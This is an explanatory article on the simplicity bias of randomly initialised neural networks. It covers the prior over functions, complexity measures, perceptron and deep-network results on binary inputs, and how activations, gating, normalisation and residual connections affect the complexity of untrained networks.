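# Do Randomly Initialised Neural Networks Behave Like Random Functions? The Biases Built into Untrained Architectures

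## What is the difference between a random network and a random function?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. This is usually done by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The standard practice is to draw the starting weights at random.

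A random network is a network whose weights have been drawn from some chosen distribution and not yet trained. Given a photograph, it will output a label, although the label has nothing to do with the picture. Many engineers treat the random start only as a way to keep training stable, but since about 2018 a line of research has studied which functions these untrained networks compute. Researchers want to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples usually generalise on real data, meaning that they give good answers on inputs outside the training set, even though they can also memorise random labels. Part of the reason might be that untrained networks are already biased towards certain functions. Measuring that bias requires an unbiased baseline, and the random function serves as one.

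### The parts of a network

The plainest design is the fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron. Its units, called neurons, sit in layers. Each neuron takes all the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight of its own, sums the products and adds one further constant, the bias. An activation function then bends the result before it goes up to the next layer. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, write the computation as a recursion:

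h₁ = W₀x + b₀,  hₗ₊₁ = Wₗ φ(hₗ) + bₗ

The list of inputs is x, each W is a grid of weights, each b is a list of biases, and φ is the activation function. The last h is the output. For a yes-or-no question the answer is 1 if that last number is above zero and 0 otherwise. Depth is the number of layers and width the number of neurons in a layer. (A bias in this sense is just an added constant. The word also means a lean towards some functions over others, and only the context tells the two apart.)

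Without φ, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a chain of multiplications and additions amounts to one multiplication and one addition. The most common choice has been the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The GELU is a smoothed ReLU that multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that number. The older tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Doubling the input of a ReLU always doubles its output, which is not true of tanh or GELU.

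Starting weights usually come from a normal or uniform distribution centred on zero, and the weight scale is that distribution's standard deviation or range. A neuron that sums many random terms gets a more variable total than one that sums few, so designers give wide layers smaller weights. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio draw each weight uniformly between −s and s, where s = √(6/(n_in + n_out)) and the two n's count the neurons on either side of the connection. Between two layers of 40 neurons, s is about 0.27. Kaiming He's recipe for ReLU networks uses a variance of 2/n_in, where the 2 makes up for the half of the signal that the ReLU discards. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) describes both recipes as ways to keep signals stable as they travel up and down a deep network. Neither was meant to favour one sort of function over another.

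### A function as a table

Two networks with quite different weights can give the same output for every input, and so compute the same function. A function is therefore best defined as a table that lists the output for each input.

Suppose the network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. The table then has 2⁷ = 128 rows, one for each possible combination of inputs. Each row can hold either output, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible tables. This system has remained a standard test case since Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used it for the main experiments in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*.

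A random function is one of those tables, chosen so that every table is equally likely, which is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each row. Most of these tables have close to 64 ones, and more than 99% have between 47 and 81. The table with 0 in every row has probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the same as any other table.

Nobody can list every possible photograph, so for image classifiers the table has to cover a chosen finite set of inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, identify a function by the labels it assigns to the training and test images. With ten classes and a hundred test images, 10¹⁰⁰ different functions assign the same labels to the training images, and only one of them labels every test image correctly.

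### Why random weights do not give random functions

Uniformly random weights need not produce a uniformly random function, because weights and tables of inputs and outputs are different ways of describing a function. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an analogy. A point in a disc can be described by its horizontal and vertical position or by its distance from the centre and its angle. If the distance and angle are drawn uniformly, half of the points land within half a radius of the centre, a region with only a quarter of the area, so the points are not spread evenly over the disc.

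The smallest possible network shows the same thing with exact numbers. Consider a single neuron with one input x, either 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when wx + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, with w and b drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The four possible tables are always 0, always 1, copy the input and flip the input. A random function would have each with probability 1/4. The neuron copies the input when b ≤ 0, so that it outputs 0 at x = 0, and w + b > 0, so that it outputs 1 at x = 1. Both conditions hold on one eighth of the square of possible (w, b) pairs. The neuron flips the input on another eighth, and each constant table takes up three eighths.

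Valle Pérez and colleagues named the general object behind this example the parameter-function map: the rule that takes a full set of weights and biases to the function that the network computes with them. The map is many-to-one. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. So does doubling all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU neuron while halving the weights coming out of it. Most small nudges to the weights also leave every row of a yes-or-no table as it was. What differs from table to table is how much of the weight space leads to it, and the prior over functions measures exactly that:

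P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, p(θ) is the distribution they are drawn from, and the bracket is 1 when the network with parameters θ computes f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the probability that a random network of a given architecture computes f. It depends on the architecture and the weight distribution, but not on any training data.

P(f) is separate from what a network can compute. Mingard and colleagues (2025) use a fully connected network of ten layers, each 40 neurons wide, that can provably produce any of the 2¹²⁸ tables with the right weights. A random draw of the weights may still have no realistic chance of producing a given table.

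On a small system, one can estimate P(f) directly by drawing weights many times, writing out the table each time, and counting how often each table appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with up to ten billion sets of weights. A table that appears once in N draws gets an estimate of 1/N however rare it really is, so they leave these tables out of most of their plots. If the networks behaved like random functions, the chance of seeing any table twice in ten billion draws would be about one in seven billion billion. But some tables appear repeatedly, so the prior is far from uniform.

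### Measuring how complex a function is

The tables that recur tend to be simple, and making that claim precise requires a measure of simplicity. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines as the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the string itself.

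Random functions are nearly always complex because there are far fewer short programs than functions. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁸ programs are shorter than 108 bits, so fewer than one in a million of the 2¹²⁸ tables can have a description that saves more than 20 bits. In *Beyond Typical Strings*, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) estimated how many strings of up to 640 bits have each value of a practical complexity score K, and found that the number grows roughly as 2ᴷ.

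No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one existed, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program might be a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that by definition needs a program of more than a million bits. In practice, finding a string's exact complexity would mean running every shorter program to check that none prints it, but some programs never stop, and no general method can identify which (the halting problem). Compressing a string therefore gives only an upper limit on its complexity.

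Researchers therefore use a compression-based measure as a stand-in, most often Lempel-Ziv complexity. The 1976 version of the algorithm, LZ76, reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words. Each word ends at the first symbol that makes it differ from every stretch starting earlier in the string, though the word and the earlier stretch may overlap. A repetitive string is cut into a few long words.

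A function of four binary inputs has a table of 16 rows, listed here in numerical order from 0000 to 1111. The function that copies its last input has the outputs 0101010101010101. The first 0 and the first 1 are new, and every later digit repeats the one two places earlier, so the string splits into three words, 0 · 1 · 01010101010101. An irregular table such as 0001101001000101 splits into six, 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101. Dingle and colleagues compute a score by averaging the number of words found reading forwards and backwards, then multiplying by log₂ of the string's length, which is 4 here. They give the all-0 and all-1 strings a score of log₂ of the length.

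| Outputs | LZ76 words | Lempel-Ziv score | Share of ones | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0101010101010101 | 3 | 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0001101001000101 | 6 | 24 | 0.375 | 0.95 |

Both of the longer entries give the same number of words when read in either direction. The last two columns show the crudest measure, the share of ones in the table, and its entropy, which is 0 when all outputs agree and 1 when they split evenly. Entropy is slightly higher for the alternating table than for the irregular one, even though the alternating table has the simpler pattern. A table with very low entropy must be simple, but one with high entropy can be simple or complex.

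Lempel-Ziv complexity has weaknesses too. The result depends on which version of the algorithm is used. LZ78, a later version that builds each word from an entry already in its dictionary plus one new symbol, cuts both the alternating and the irregular string into seven words, so it cannot distinguish them at this length. The score also depends on the order of the rows. Copying the second input is no harder than copying the last, but its table, 0000111100001111, scores 16, while the table for the last input scores 12. Valle Pérez and colleagues judge this effect negligible when the rows are in a simple order. The algorithm also finds only repetition, so it rates the digits of π as highly complex even though a short program can generate them.

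Networks with continuous inputs and outputs need other measures. Teney and colleagues evaluate their networks on a 64 × 64 grid of points, which turns the function into a small greyscale image, and split that image into waves. Their Fourier measure is the average frequency of the waves, weighted by size. It is low for a smooth function and high for one that flips rapidly between neighbouring points. Very different functions can have the same average. For example, a function with a wave of size 3 at frequency 1 and another of size 1 at frequency 5 scores 2, the same as a pure wave at frequency 2. Teney and colleagues checked that their random networks did not have such two-peaked spectra. Their polynomial measure uses Chebyshev polynomials instead of waves, so a straight line scores low and a curve with many turns scores high. On their random networks, these measures and Lempel-Ziv complexity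 agree closely.

### Untrained networks, training and generalisation

The claim that neural networks favour simple functions can be an answer to three separate questions, and treating evidence about one as evidence about another causes much confusion.

P(f) is the probability that an untrained network computes the function f. It depends on the architecture and the weight scale, but not on the training method, because the network has not been trained.

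Many functions fit the training examples perfectly, and training ends at one of them. Which one may depend on both the untrained network's bias towards certain functions and the optimiser itself. The optimiser's effect is clear in some cases. For example, when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on a linear model moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites this result as part of the prevailing explanation of why trained networks do well.

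Whether a trained network generalises depends as much on the data as on the network. A bias towards simple functions helps only when the true rule is simple. If the true table is a random function and a learner has seen 64 of its 128 rows, the other 64 are fresh coin tosses, and no learner can expect to get more than half of them right. Mingard and colleagues (2025) also distinguish why networks with so many weights generalise at all from how to make a network that already generalises do better. Their work on P(f) addresses only the first question.

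Much of the older evidence is described as spectral bias, a term that usually refers to an effect of training. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues introduced the term in a 2019 paper. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explains it with an experiment in which a ReLU network is trained by gradient descent to fit a sum of waves of equal size, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fits the low-frequency waves well before the high-frequency ones. This shows the order in which the network learns, but it doesn't directly measure what the network computed before training.

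The separation is not perfectly clean. Rahaman and colleagues also argued that the volume of weights able to represent a high frequency shrinks as the frequency rises, which is a claim about the weight space and holds with or without training. The term *simplicity bias* is also ambiguous, because Valle Pérez and colleagues use it for random networks while many other papers use it for trained ones. Unless an author specifies "at initialisation" or "after training", readers often cannot tell which claim is being made.

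## Which functions do random networks compute on small yes-or-no problems?

With only a few binary inputs, we can calculate P(f) exactly or estimate it by counting. The smallest interesting case is short enough to write out on one page.

### A perceptron with two inputs

A perceptron is a network with no hidden layers, just a single neuron that outputs 1 if its weighted total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs and no added constant, and its weights w₁ and w₂ are drawn independently from one normal distribution centred on zero. At input 00 the total is zero, so the output is always 0. The total is w₂ at 01, w₁ at 10, and w₁ + w₂ at 11, and the signs of these totals determine the other three outputs.

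| Weights | Outputs at 00, 01, 10, 11 | Ones | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0000 | 0 | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 0010 | 1 | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 0100 | 1 | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive and larger in size, w₂ negative | 0011 | 2 | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive and larger in size, w₁ negative | 0101 | 2 | 1/8 |
| Both positive | 0111 | 3 | 1/4 |

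Only six of the 16 possible tables occur. Eight of the other ten are impossible because they have a 1 at input 00. The table 0001 (output 1 only if both inputs are 1) would need two weights that are zero or negative but have a positive sum, and 0110 (output 1 if the inputs differ) would need two positive weights whose sum is not positive. "Always 0" has probability 1/4, against 1/16 for a random function. The number of ones is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, whereas a random function has two ones with probability 6/16.

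The even spread over the number of ones does not depend on the normal distribution. Suppose w₁ always happened to be larger in size than w₂. Then 0010 and 0101 would never appear, 0100 and 0011 would each have probability 1/4, and the number of ones would still be uniform. Mingard and colleagues (2019) proved the general result. For a perceptron with n binary inputs and no added constant, the probability of a table with t ones is

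P(t) = 2⁻ⁿ for every t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1,

as long as flipping the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged.

The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and draws only their signs at random. Let A be the set of weights that come out positive. Any input x switches on some set X of weights. Let Y be the weights that belong to A or to X but not to both. The sizes in Y add up to the sizes in A minus the perceptron's total at x, so the perceptron outputs 1 at x exactly when the sizes in Y add up to less than those in A. Across the 2ⁿ inputs, Y takes each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of weights exactly once. The number of ones in the table is therefore the number of sets with a smaller sum than A, which is A's position when all the sets are ranked by sum. Each of the 2ⁿ equally likely sign patterns gives a different A and hence a different position, so all positions are equally likely.

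When every number of ones is equally likely, nearly constant tables are favoured because there are so few of them. With seven inputs, the always-0 table has probability 1/128, about 3 × 10³⁶ times its probability if tables were chosen uniformly at random. The seven tables with a single 1 that the perceptron can compute share another 1/128, an average of 1/896 each. Many more tables have roughly equal numbers of zeros and ones, so each has a lower average probability. A perceptron with five inputs can compute 370 tables with 16 ones, which have an average probability of 1/11,840 each, compared with 1/32 for the always-0 table.

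Part of this excess arises because a perceptron cannot compute most tables. Even with an added constant, it can produce only about 8.4 billion of the 3 × 10³⁸ tables on seven inputs. A fair test of the bias needs a network that can produce all of them, and that requires hidden layers.

Mingard and colleagues (2019) showed that extra layers without an activation function leave the distribution of the number of ones unchanged, but ReLU layers change it. In the infinite-width limit, each additional ReLU layer lowers the average entropy of the computed table or leaves it the same, for any set of inputs. The proof covers networks with no added constants, networks with large ones and, beyond a certain depth, networks with small ones. In their experiments with seven inputs, the distribution stayed fairly flat in the middle and rose at both ends as they added layers. With enough layers, each of the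 two constant tables had a probability of nearly one half.

### Ten layers and a hundred million draws

The most detailed measurement of P(f) itself comes from Mingard and colleagues (2025), who used the seven-input system and the ten-layer network that can produce all 2¹²⁸ tables. They drew 100 million sets of weights for each setting and counted the resulting tables. Most of the networks used tanh, with weight scales from 1 to 8, but they also measured a ReLU network. The weight scales leave out a division by the square root of the layer's width, so with 40 neurons a scale of 1 means an actual standard deviation of about 0.16.

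Ranked from most to least common, the tables from the ReLU network and from the tanh network at weight scale 1 closely follow Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

P(r) = 1 / (128 ln 2 × r)

The number 128 ln 2, about 89, comes from requiring the probabilities of all 2¹²⁸ tables to add up to 1, not from fitting the data. The formula gives about 1% for the most probable table and 0.001% for the thousandth. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier found the same curve for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and the curve hardly changed when they varied the distribution of the weights.

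If the law held down to the last table, P(f) would span 39 orders of magnitude. The experiments cover only the top of that range. By the formula, only about the first million tables have an expected count of at least one in 100 million draws, and they hold about a sixth of the total probability. The law's predictions for the remaining tables are extrapolation, although there is a check on a smaller system. With four inputs there are only 65,536 tables, and in the *Supplementary Information* of Mingard, Rees and colleagues, the tanh network at weight scale 1 produced some of them far less often than the once in 65,536 draws expected from uniform sampling.

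At weight scale 1, the common tables are all simple, and P(f) falls roughly exponentially as Lempel-Ziv complexity rises.

### Why a complex function cannot be common

This pattern follows an upper bound that Dingle and colleagues derived in 2018 for a wide class of systems that turn inputs into outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to networks by treating the weights as the input and the table as the output:

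P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the approximate complexity of the table, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f.

The idea comes from the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of 20 bits comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰, so a string whose shortest program has K bits appears with probability at least 2⁻ᴷ. Levin proved that the string's probability cannot exceed 2⁻ᴷ by more than a constant factor. The theorem applies to a universal computer running random programs, and a neural network is far more limited.

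A similar limit holds for simpler machines. Suppose a random network computes the table f with probability 1/1000. At most 1000 tables can be at least as probable as f, because probabilities add up to no more than 1. Anyone who knows the architecture and the weight distribution could in principle rank all the tables by probability and specify f by its rank, which takes about ten bits. More generally, f has a description of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the network and the ranking procedure. A table with no short description must therefore be rare. The constants a and b allow for the fixed number of bits and for the use of a computable measure in place of true Kolmogorov complexity.

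*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists other systems that show the same pattern, including the folded shapes of RNA and proteins and models of financial markets. However, the bound's fixed cost is negligible only when the tables are much more complex than the network's description, which is true for large n but doubtful for a table of 128 bits. Mingard and colleagues (2019) accept that theory does not yet fully explain why the bound works so well for small systems with computable measures.

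The bound also doesn't prove that any bias exists, because a network that produced every table with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ would satisfy it too. The perceptron theorem matters because it derives a bias from the weights alone.

The bound is only an upper limit, and some simple tables have probabilities far below it. With five inputs, the function that outputs 1 when the last two inputs agree has the table 1001 repeated eight times. Its Lempel-Ziv score is 20, the same as for 0011 repeated eight times, which copies the fourth input. Yet Mingard and colleagues never saw the 1001 table in 100 million draws. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so all such outputs together can have only a small share of the total probability.

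### Why the distribution over complexity is nearly flat

Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that at weight scale 1, the probability P(K) that a random network computes some function of complexity K is nearly flat. The network is therefore about as likely to compute a function of high complexity as one of low complexity. This happens because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, while the probability of each falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so the two factors cancel.

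Zipf's law gives the same result. Under the formula above, the tables between any rank r and rank 2r have a combined probability of ln 2 / (128 ln 2) = 1/128. If simple tables come first in the ranking and the number of tables doubles with each extra bit of complexity, then each level of complexity has the same total probability.

A random network is about as likely to compute a complicated function as a simple one, whereas a random function is almost always complicated. Because complicated functions far outnumber simple ones, a random network is biased towards individual simple functions. It is vastly more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complicated one.

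A small change in the exponent would break this cancellation. If P(f) fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead of 2⁻ᴷ, P(K) would grow as 2^(0.1K), and functions of complexity 120 would be about a thousand times as probable in total as functions of complexity 20. Tanh networks with large weights are an extreme case, because successive layers push similar inputs apart. At weight scale 8, with ten layers, no table appeared twice in 100 million draws. Extrapolating from the complexities they observed, Mingard and colleagues (2025) estimate that the simplest tables are still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average table. But the average is 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so even the simplest tables have a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and almost every draw gives a complex function. The ReLU network's prior, by contrast, barely changes with the weight scale.

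Both networks are biased towards simplicity. The main difference between them is whether that bias is strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. This difference also shows in how well the networks generalise after training.

### How far an input must change before its label flips

Seven inputs are very few, and in the *Peer Review File* published with the 2025 paper, one referee called the set-up "extremely unrealistic" and did not accept that it captured enough of the problem. The researchers compared the set-up to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of magnetism that physicists use because it keeps the essential behaviour. They also added an experiment with 128 binary inputs, but they trained the networks, so it did not measure P(f) on a larger system.

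De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) give better evidence on scale in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*. Their theorems concern infinitely wide random networks with n-bit inputs, for large n. They count how many bits of a single input string must change before the network's label changes, which doesn't require writing out a table.

For a random function, the nearest string with a different label is almost always one bit away, because a string of n bits has n neighbours that differ from it in one bit, and each has an even chance of the opposite label. Flipping bits at random changes the label after two flips on average. For a random ReLU network, the nearest string with a different label is on average at least √(n / (2π ln n)) bits away, and the number of random flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to n. In simulations it was about n/3. With 1000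 bits, the nearest string with a different label would therefore be at least about five bits away on average, and changing the label would take over 300 random flips.

Changing a random network's label usually takes many bit flips because each bit has only a small influence on the number whose sign determines the label. Flipping one bit of a ReLU network's input shifts that number by a random amount whose variance is at most 4/n of the number's own variance. If the shifts are independent, they partly cancel, so after h flips the variance of the total shift is at most 4h/n of the number's own. It therefore takes around n/4 flips or more for the shift to become large enough to change the sign. Someone who can choose which bits to flip needs only about √(n / ln n) flips. The strongest shifts are about √(ln n) times as large as a typical one, and they add up without cancelling if they all go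 in the same direction.

De Palma and colleagues checked the formula on networks with two hidden layers, averaging over 1000 random networks for each input length. The measured constant in front of √(n / ln n) was 0.405, compared with a predicted 0.399.

Their result also shows that random ReLU networks are biased towards functions that are insensitive to small input changes, not towards all functions with short programs. A function that rarely changes its label when the input changes slightly must be simple, but some simple functions are highly sensitive. Parity, which outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, has a very short program, but flipping any single bit changes its label. The theorem implies that the probability that a random ReLU network computes parity shrinks exponentially as n grows. For tanh networks, the dependence on n is the same, but the constant in front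 can shrink exponentially with the number of layers, which fits the weaker bias at large weight scales.

### Does the result depend on the order of the rows?

The Lempel-Ziv score depends on the order of the rows, and reordering them could turn any table with 64 ones into 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which is about as simple as a table can be.

Mingard and colleagues reply in their supplement that a complicated order has to be counted as part of the description. A count of the possible orders supports this. There are 128! ways to order 128 rows, so specifying an arbitrary one takes about 716 bits. That is more than five times the length of the table itself, so an arbitrary order can hide all of the table's complexity. The natural orders list the rows as binary numbers and differ only in which of the seven inputs comes first, second and so on. There are 5040 of these, and specifying one takes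 13 bits.

The more convincing answer is that the bias also appears under measures that do not depend on row order. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that P(f) correlates with the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and with two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. When Mingard and colleagues repeated their measurement of P(K) with a formula-based measure, networks at weight scale 8 again looked much more like random functions than networks at weight scale 1. De Palma and colleagues' count of bit flips does not depend on row order either.

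Images have no natural table to compress, so both groups measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a differently labelled point within a small distance. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied random convolutional networks, which use the same small filters across the whole image, to 1000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Labellings with a lower ratio were more probable. Mingard and colleagues (2025) applied 20,000 random ten-layer tanh networks to 1000 handwritten digits. Raising the weight scale from 1 to 2 made complex labellings much more common. These samples can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings, but the results agree in direction with those for seven inputs.

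### Is the bias only towards nearly constant functions?

A more serious objection is that a table with very few ones is automatically simple, so a preference for lopsided tables would look like a preference for simplicity on any chart of P(f) against complexity.

The uniform distribution of the number of ones in the perceptron theorem would by itself make simple tables far more common than they are among random functions. Suppose a procedure picks the number of ones uniformly from 0 to 128 and then places them at random. It has a 17% chance of producing a table with at most ten ones or at most ten zeros, and such a table can be described in about 55 bits. The chance that a random function has a description that short is less than 2⁻⁷².

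Testing for any other bias requires comparing functions with the same number of ones. Mingard and colleagues (2019) did this for the perceptron. With five inputs and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability of the alternating table 0101… can be calculated exactly. The last weight must be positive and the other four negative, which has probability 1/32. Given those signs, the last weight must also be larger in magnitude than the other four combined, which has probability 1/120. The table's probability is therefore 1/3840, about three times the average of 1/11,840 for tables with 16 ones. With normally distributed weights, the ratio is about ten.

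They found the same thing with seven inputs. Among tables with 64 ones, the seven most common were those that copy a single input, and more complex tables tended to be rarer. The most common tables with 47 ones were less probable than those seven. Because 47 is odd, these tables can't be a short pattern repeated across all 128 rows, so none is as simple as the alternating one.

The preference for lopsided tables disappears if the inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 and the perceptron has no added constant. Such a perceptron gives opposite labels to opposite inputs, so every table it computes has exactly as many ones as zeros. The probabilities of the tables were still very unequal, and tables with lower Lempel-Ziv complexity were again more common.

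So the perceptron has a bias towards simple patterns beyond its bias towards constant outputs, but it is the smaller of the two. The most common tables with 64 ones were still considerably rarer than the most common tables overall, and a factor of three or ten is small compared with the range of P(f). All of these comparisons between tables with equal numbers of ones use perceptrons, so they do not show the relative sizes of the two biases in a ten-layer network, where ReLU layers strengthen the bias towards constant tables.

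## Which parts of an architecture make random networks simple or complex?

On seven binary inputs, ReLU networks behaved much the same at every weight scale, while tanh networks with large weights computed almost only complex functions. That comparison covers only two activation functions, and modern architectures contain many other parts. Teney and colleagues changed one part at a time in random fully connected networks and measured how complex the resulting functions were. Their inputs and outputs are continuous, so the outputs are not thresholded to binary values.

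### From random weights to a complexity score

Each network takes two numbers between −1 and 1 and outputs one number. Teney and colleagues drew every added constant uniformly between −1 and 1, and every weight uniformly between −αs and αs, where s is the limit of Glorot and Bengio's range and α is a multiplier they varied. Setting α = 1 gives the usual initialisation. They then plotted each network's outputs as the 64 × 64 grey image described earlier, with black for the lowest output and white for the highest.

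In the discrete Fourier transform of this image, a pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂) labels each wave and gives the number of cycles it completes across the image in each direction. The count stops at 32, the most that 64 points can register. If |f̃(k)| is the size of wave k, the score is

C(f) = Σₖ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σₖ |f̃(k)|, where ‖k‖ = √(k₁² + k₂²)

A single wave with three cycles across the image scores 3. White noise, in which all waves have the same size on average, scores between 24 and 25. Multiplying a function by a constant doesn't change its score.

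A straight ramp from black to white scores about 8.7 on the first measure, higher than a smooth wave with eight full cycles. The transform treats the image as a tile that repeats in every direction, so the ramp jumps from white back to black where two copies meet, and representing that jump takes many high-frequency waves. This is one reason to use the second measure, for which Teney and colleagues used Chebyshev polynomials up to order 100. The ramp is a polynomial of order 1, so it scores 1 on that measure.

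For the Lempel-Ziv measure, they rounded the outputs to ten levels and read the image column by column. Reading it in a snake, zigzag or spiral order made very little difference. They rescaled each measure so that the values observed across the study ran from 0 to 1, so "low complexity" in their results means low compared with the most complex function they observed.

### Activation functions

For each activation function, Teney and colleagues tried depths from one to six layers and ten weight scales.

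| Activation | Formula | Largest weight multiplier α | Complexity as depth and weights grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 10 | stays low |
| GELU | x times the normal probability below x | 10 | low, rises slightly |
| Swish | x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | 10 | low, rises slightly |
| SELU | a scaled ReLU with a curved negative side | 10 | low, rises slightly |
| Tanh | tanh(x) | 50 | rises sharply |
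| Gaussian | e^(−x²/2) | 30 | rises sharply |
| Sine | sin(x) | 20 | rises sharply |

Virtually all the ReLU networks were simple, and their complexity was essentially the same from one random draw to the next. In the seven-input experiments, by contrast, a random network was about as likely to compute a complicated table as a simple one. The inputs probably explain much of the difference. Neighbouring grid points are only 0.03 apart, so a smooth function barely changes between them and compresses well. Binary inputs are the corners of a cube, and flipping one bit out of seven is a large step, so an equally smooth function can produce an irregular table. Rescaling complexity to a range that includes white noise also makes the differences between ReLU networks look smaller.

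GELU's slight drift approaches a limit because a GELU network with very large weights is almost a ReLU network. GELU nearly equals its input when the input is large and positive, and is nearly zero when the input is large and negative.

The weight multipliers in the table affect how to interpret the tanh result. Teney and colleagues note that these scales are larger than the ones normally used to start training, and argue that the large internal signals found in trained networks would have the same effect. That may well be right, but the experiment does not show that a tanh network at its ordinary starting scale is complex. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, and small weights keep the signal there. ReLU's simplicity, by contrast, doesn't depend on the weight scale, because of how the activation changes the similarity of two inputs from layer to layer.

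### Width, biases, gating, normalisation and skips

The other parts change what a layer does with the weighted sums h = Wx + b, which it would normally pass straight to the activation φ.

| Component | What the layer computes | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Width | φ(h) with more neurons | none |
| Size of the biases | φ(h) with larger or smaller b | none |
| Gating | φ(h) × σ(W′x + b′), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | rises with depth and weight scale, even with ReLU |
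| Layer normalisation | φ((h − mean) / standard deviation) | stops depending on weight scale, for every activation |
| Residual connection | h + φ(h) | falls to some of the lowest levels, for every activation and depth |

Teney and colleagues were surprised that adding neurons to a layer did not change the distribution of functions that random networks produce, since a wider network can represent more functions after training. They attribute this to the neurons' contributions averaging out.

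Gating raises complexity because it multiplies signals, and multiplying waves creates new frequencies. For example, the product of a wave with three cycles and a wave with five is a sum of two waves, one with two cycles and one with eight. With large weights, the S-shaped curve also acts like an on-off switch, which adds abrupt jumps to the function. Signals are also multiplied in attention, the central operation in transformers (the architecture behind today's language models).

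Layer normalisation is harder to classify. Teney and colleagues list it among the components that lower complexity, but they observed that it removes the effect of weight scale, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any overall enlargement of h. A normalised network therefore keeps whatever complexity its activation gives at that one fixed scale. Most versions then multiply the normalised signal by a trainable number, and for activations sensitive to scale, changing this number changes the network's complexity.

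Their residual connection is also unusual because it skips only the activation, whereas the common design skips the weights as well. With tanh and large weights, h can become very large while tanh(h) never exceeds 1 in size, so h + tanh(h) is close to h and the layer is almost linear. Some of the large effect may come from this choice.

*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested the common design, in which a block's input is added to the output of a small ReLU network with layer normalisation in front. The paper develops networks for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. It used the Neural Redshift code to score 100 random draws of each architecture. Residual connections and layer normalisation each made the random functions simpler, and the two together had a larger effect than either alone. The test extends the result to standard residual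 blocks and to a much wider range of inputs, from −100 to 100 on a grid of 300 × 300 points, but it is not an independent check of the measure because it uses the same code.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite effect for one component. Their networks also standardise each input by its running average and variance, and removing that step made the random functions simpler. They suspect this happened because they evaluated the networks on an evenly spaced grid, while the step is meant to handle unevenly spread inputs. Any score of this kind depends on the inputs used to evaluate the network.

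### A network whose random functions are white noise

To show that simplicity is optional, Teney and colleagues built a network without it:

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ sin(ωₖ · x + pₖ)

A sine network with one hidden layer can have fixed input weights ωₖ, one for each frequency in the Fourier transform, so that only the amplitudes aₖ and phases pₖ are drawn at random and trained. All frequencies are treated the same way, so a random draw looks like white noise at any weight scale.

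On the grid, this network is close to the random function of the earlier sections. If the wave coefficients are independent and normally distributed, the pixel values are too, because the Fourier transform acts like a rotation, which preserves both properties.

That explains the result when Teney and colleagues trained the network by gradient descent on 40% of the pixels of a photograph. The network reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its output on the remaining pixels looked essentially random. Networks with standard activations, trained the same way, filled the gaps with recognisable parts of the picture.

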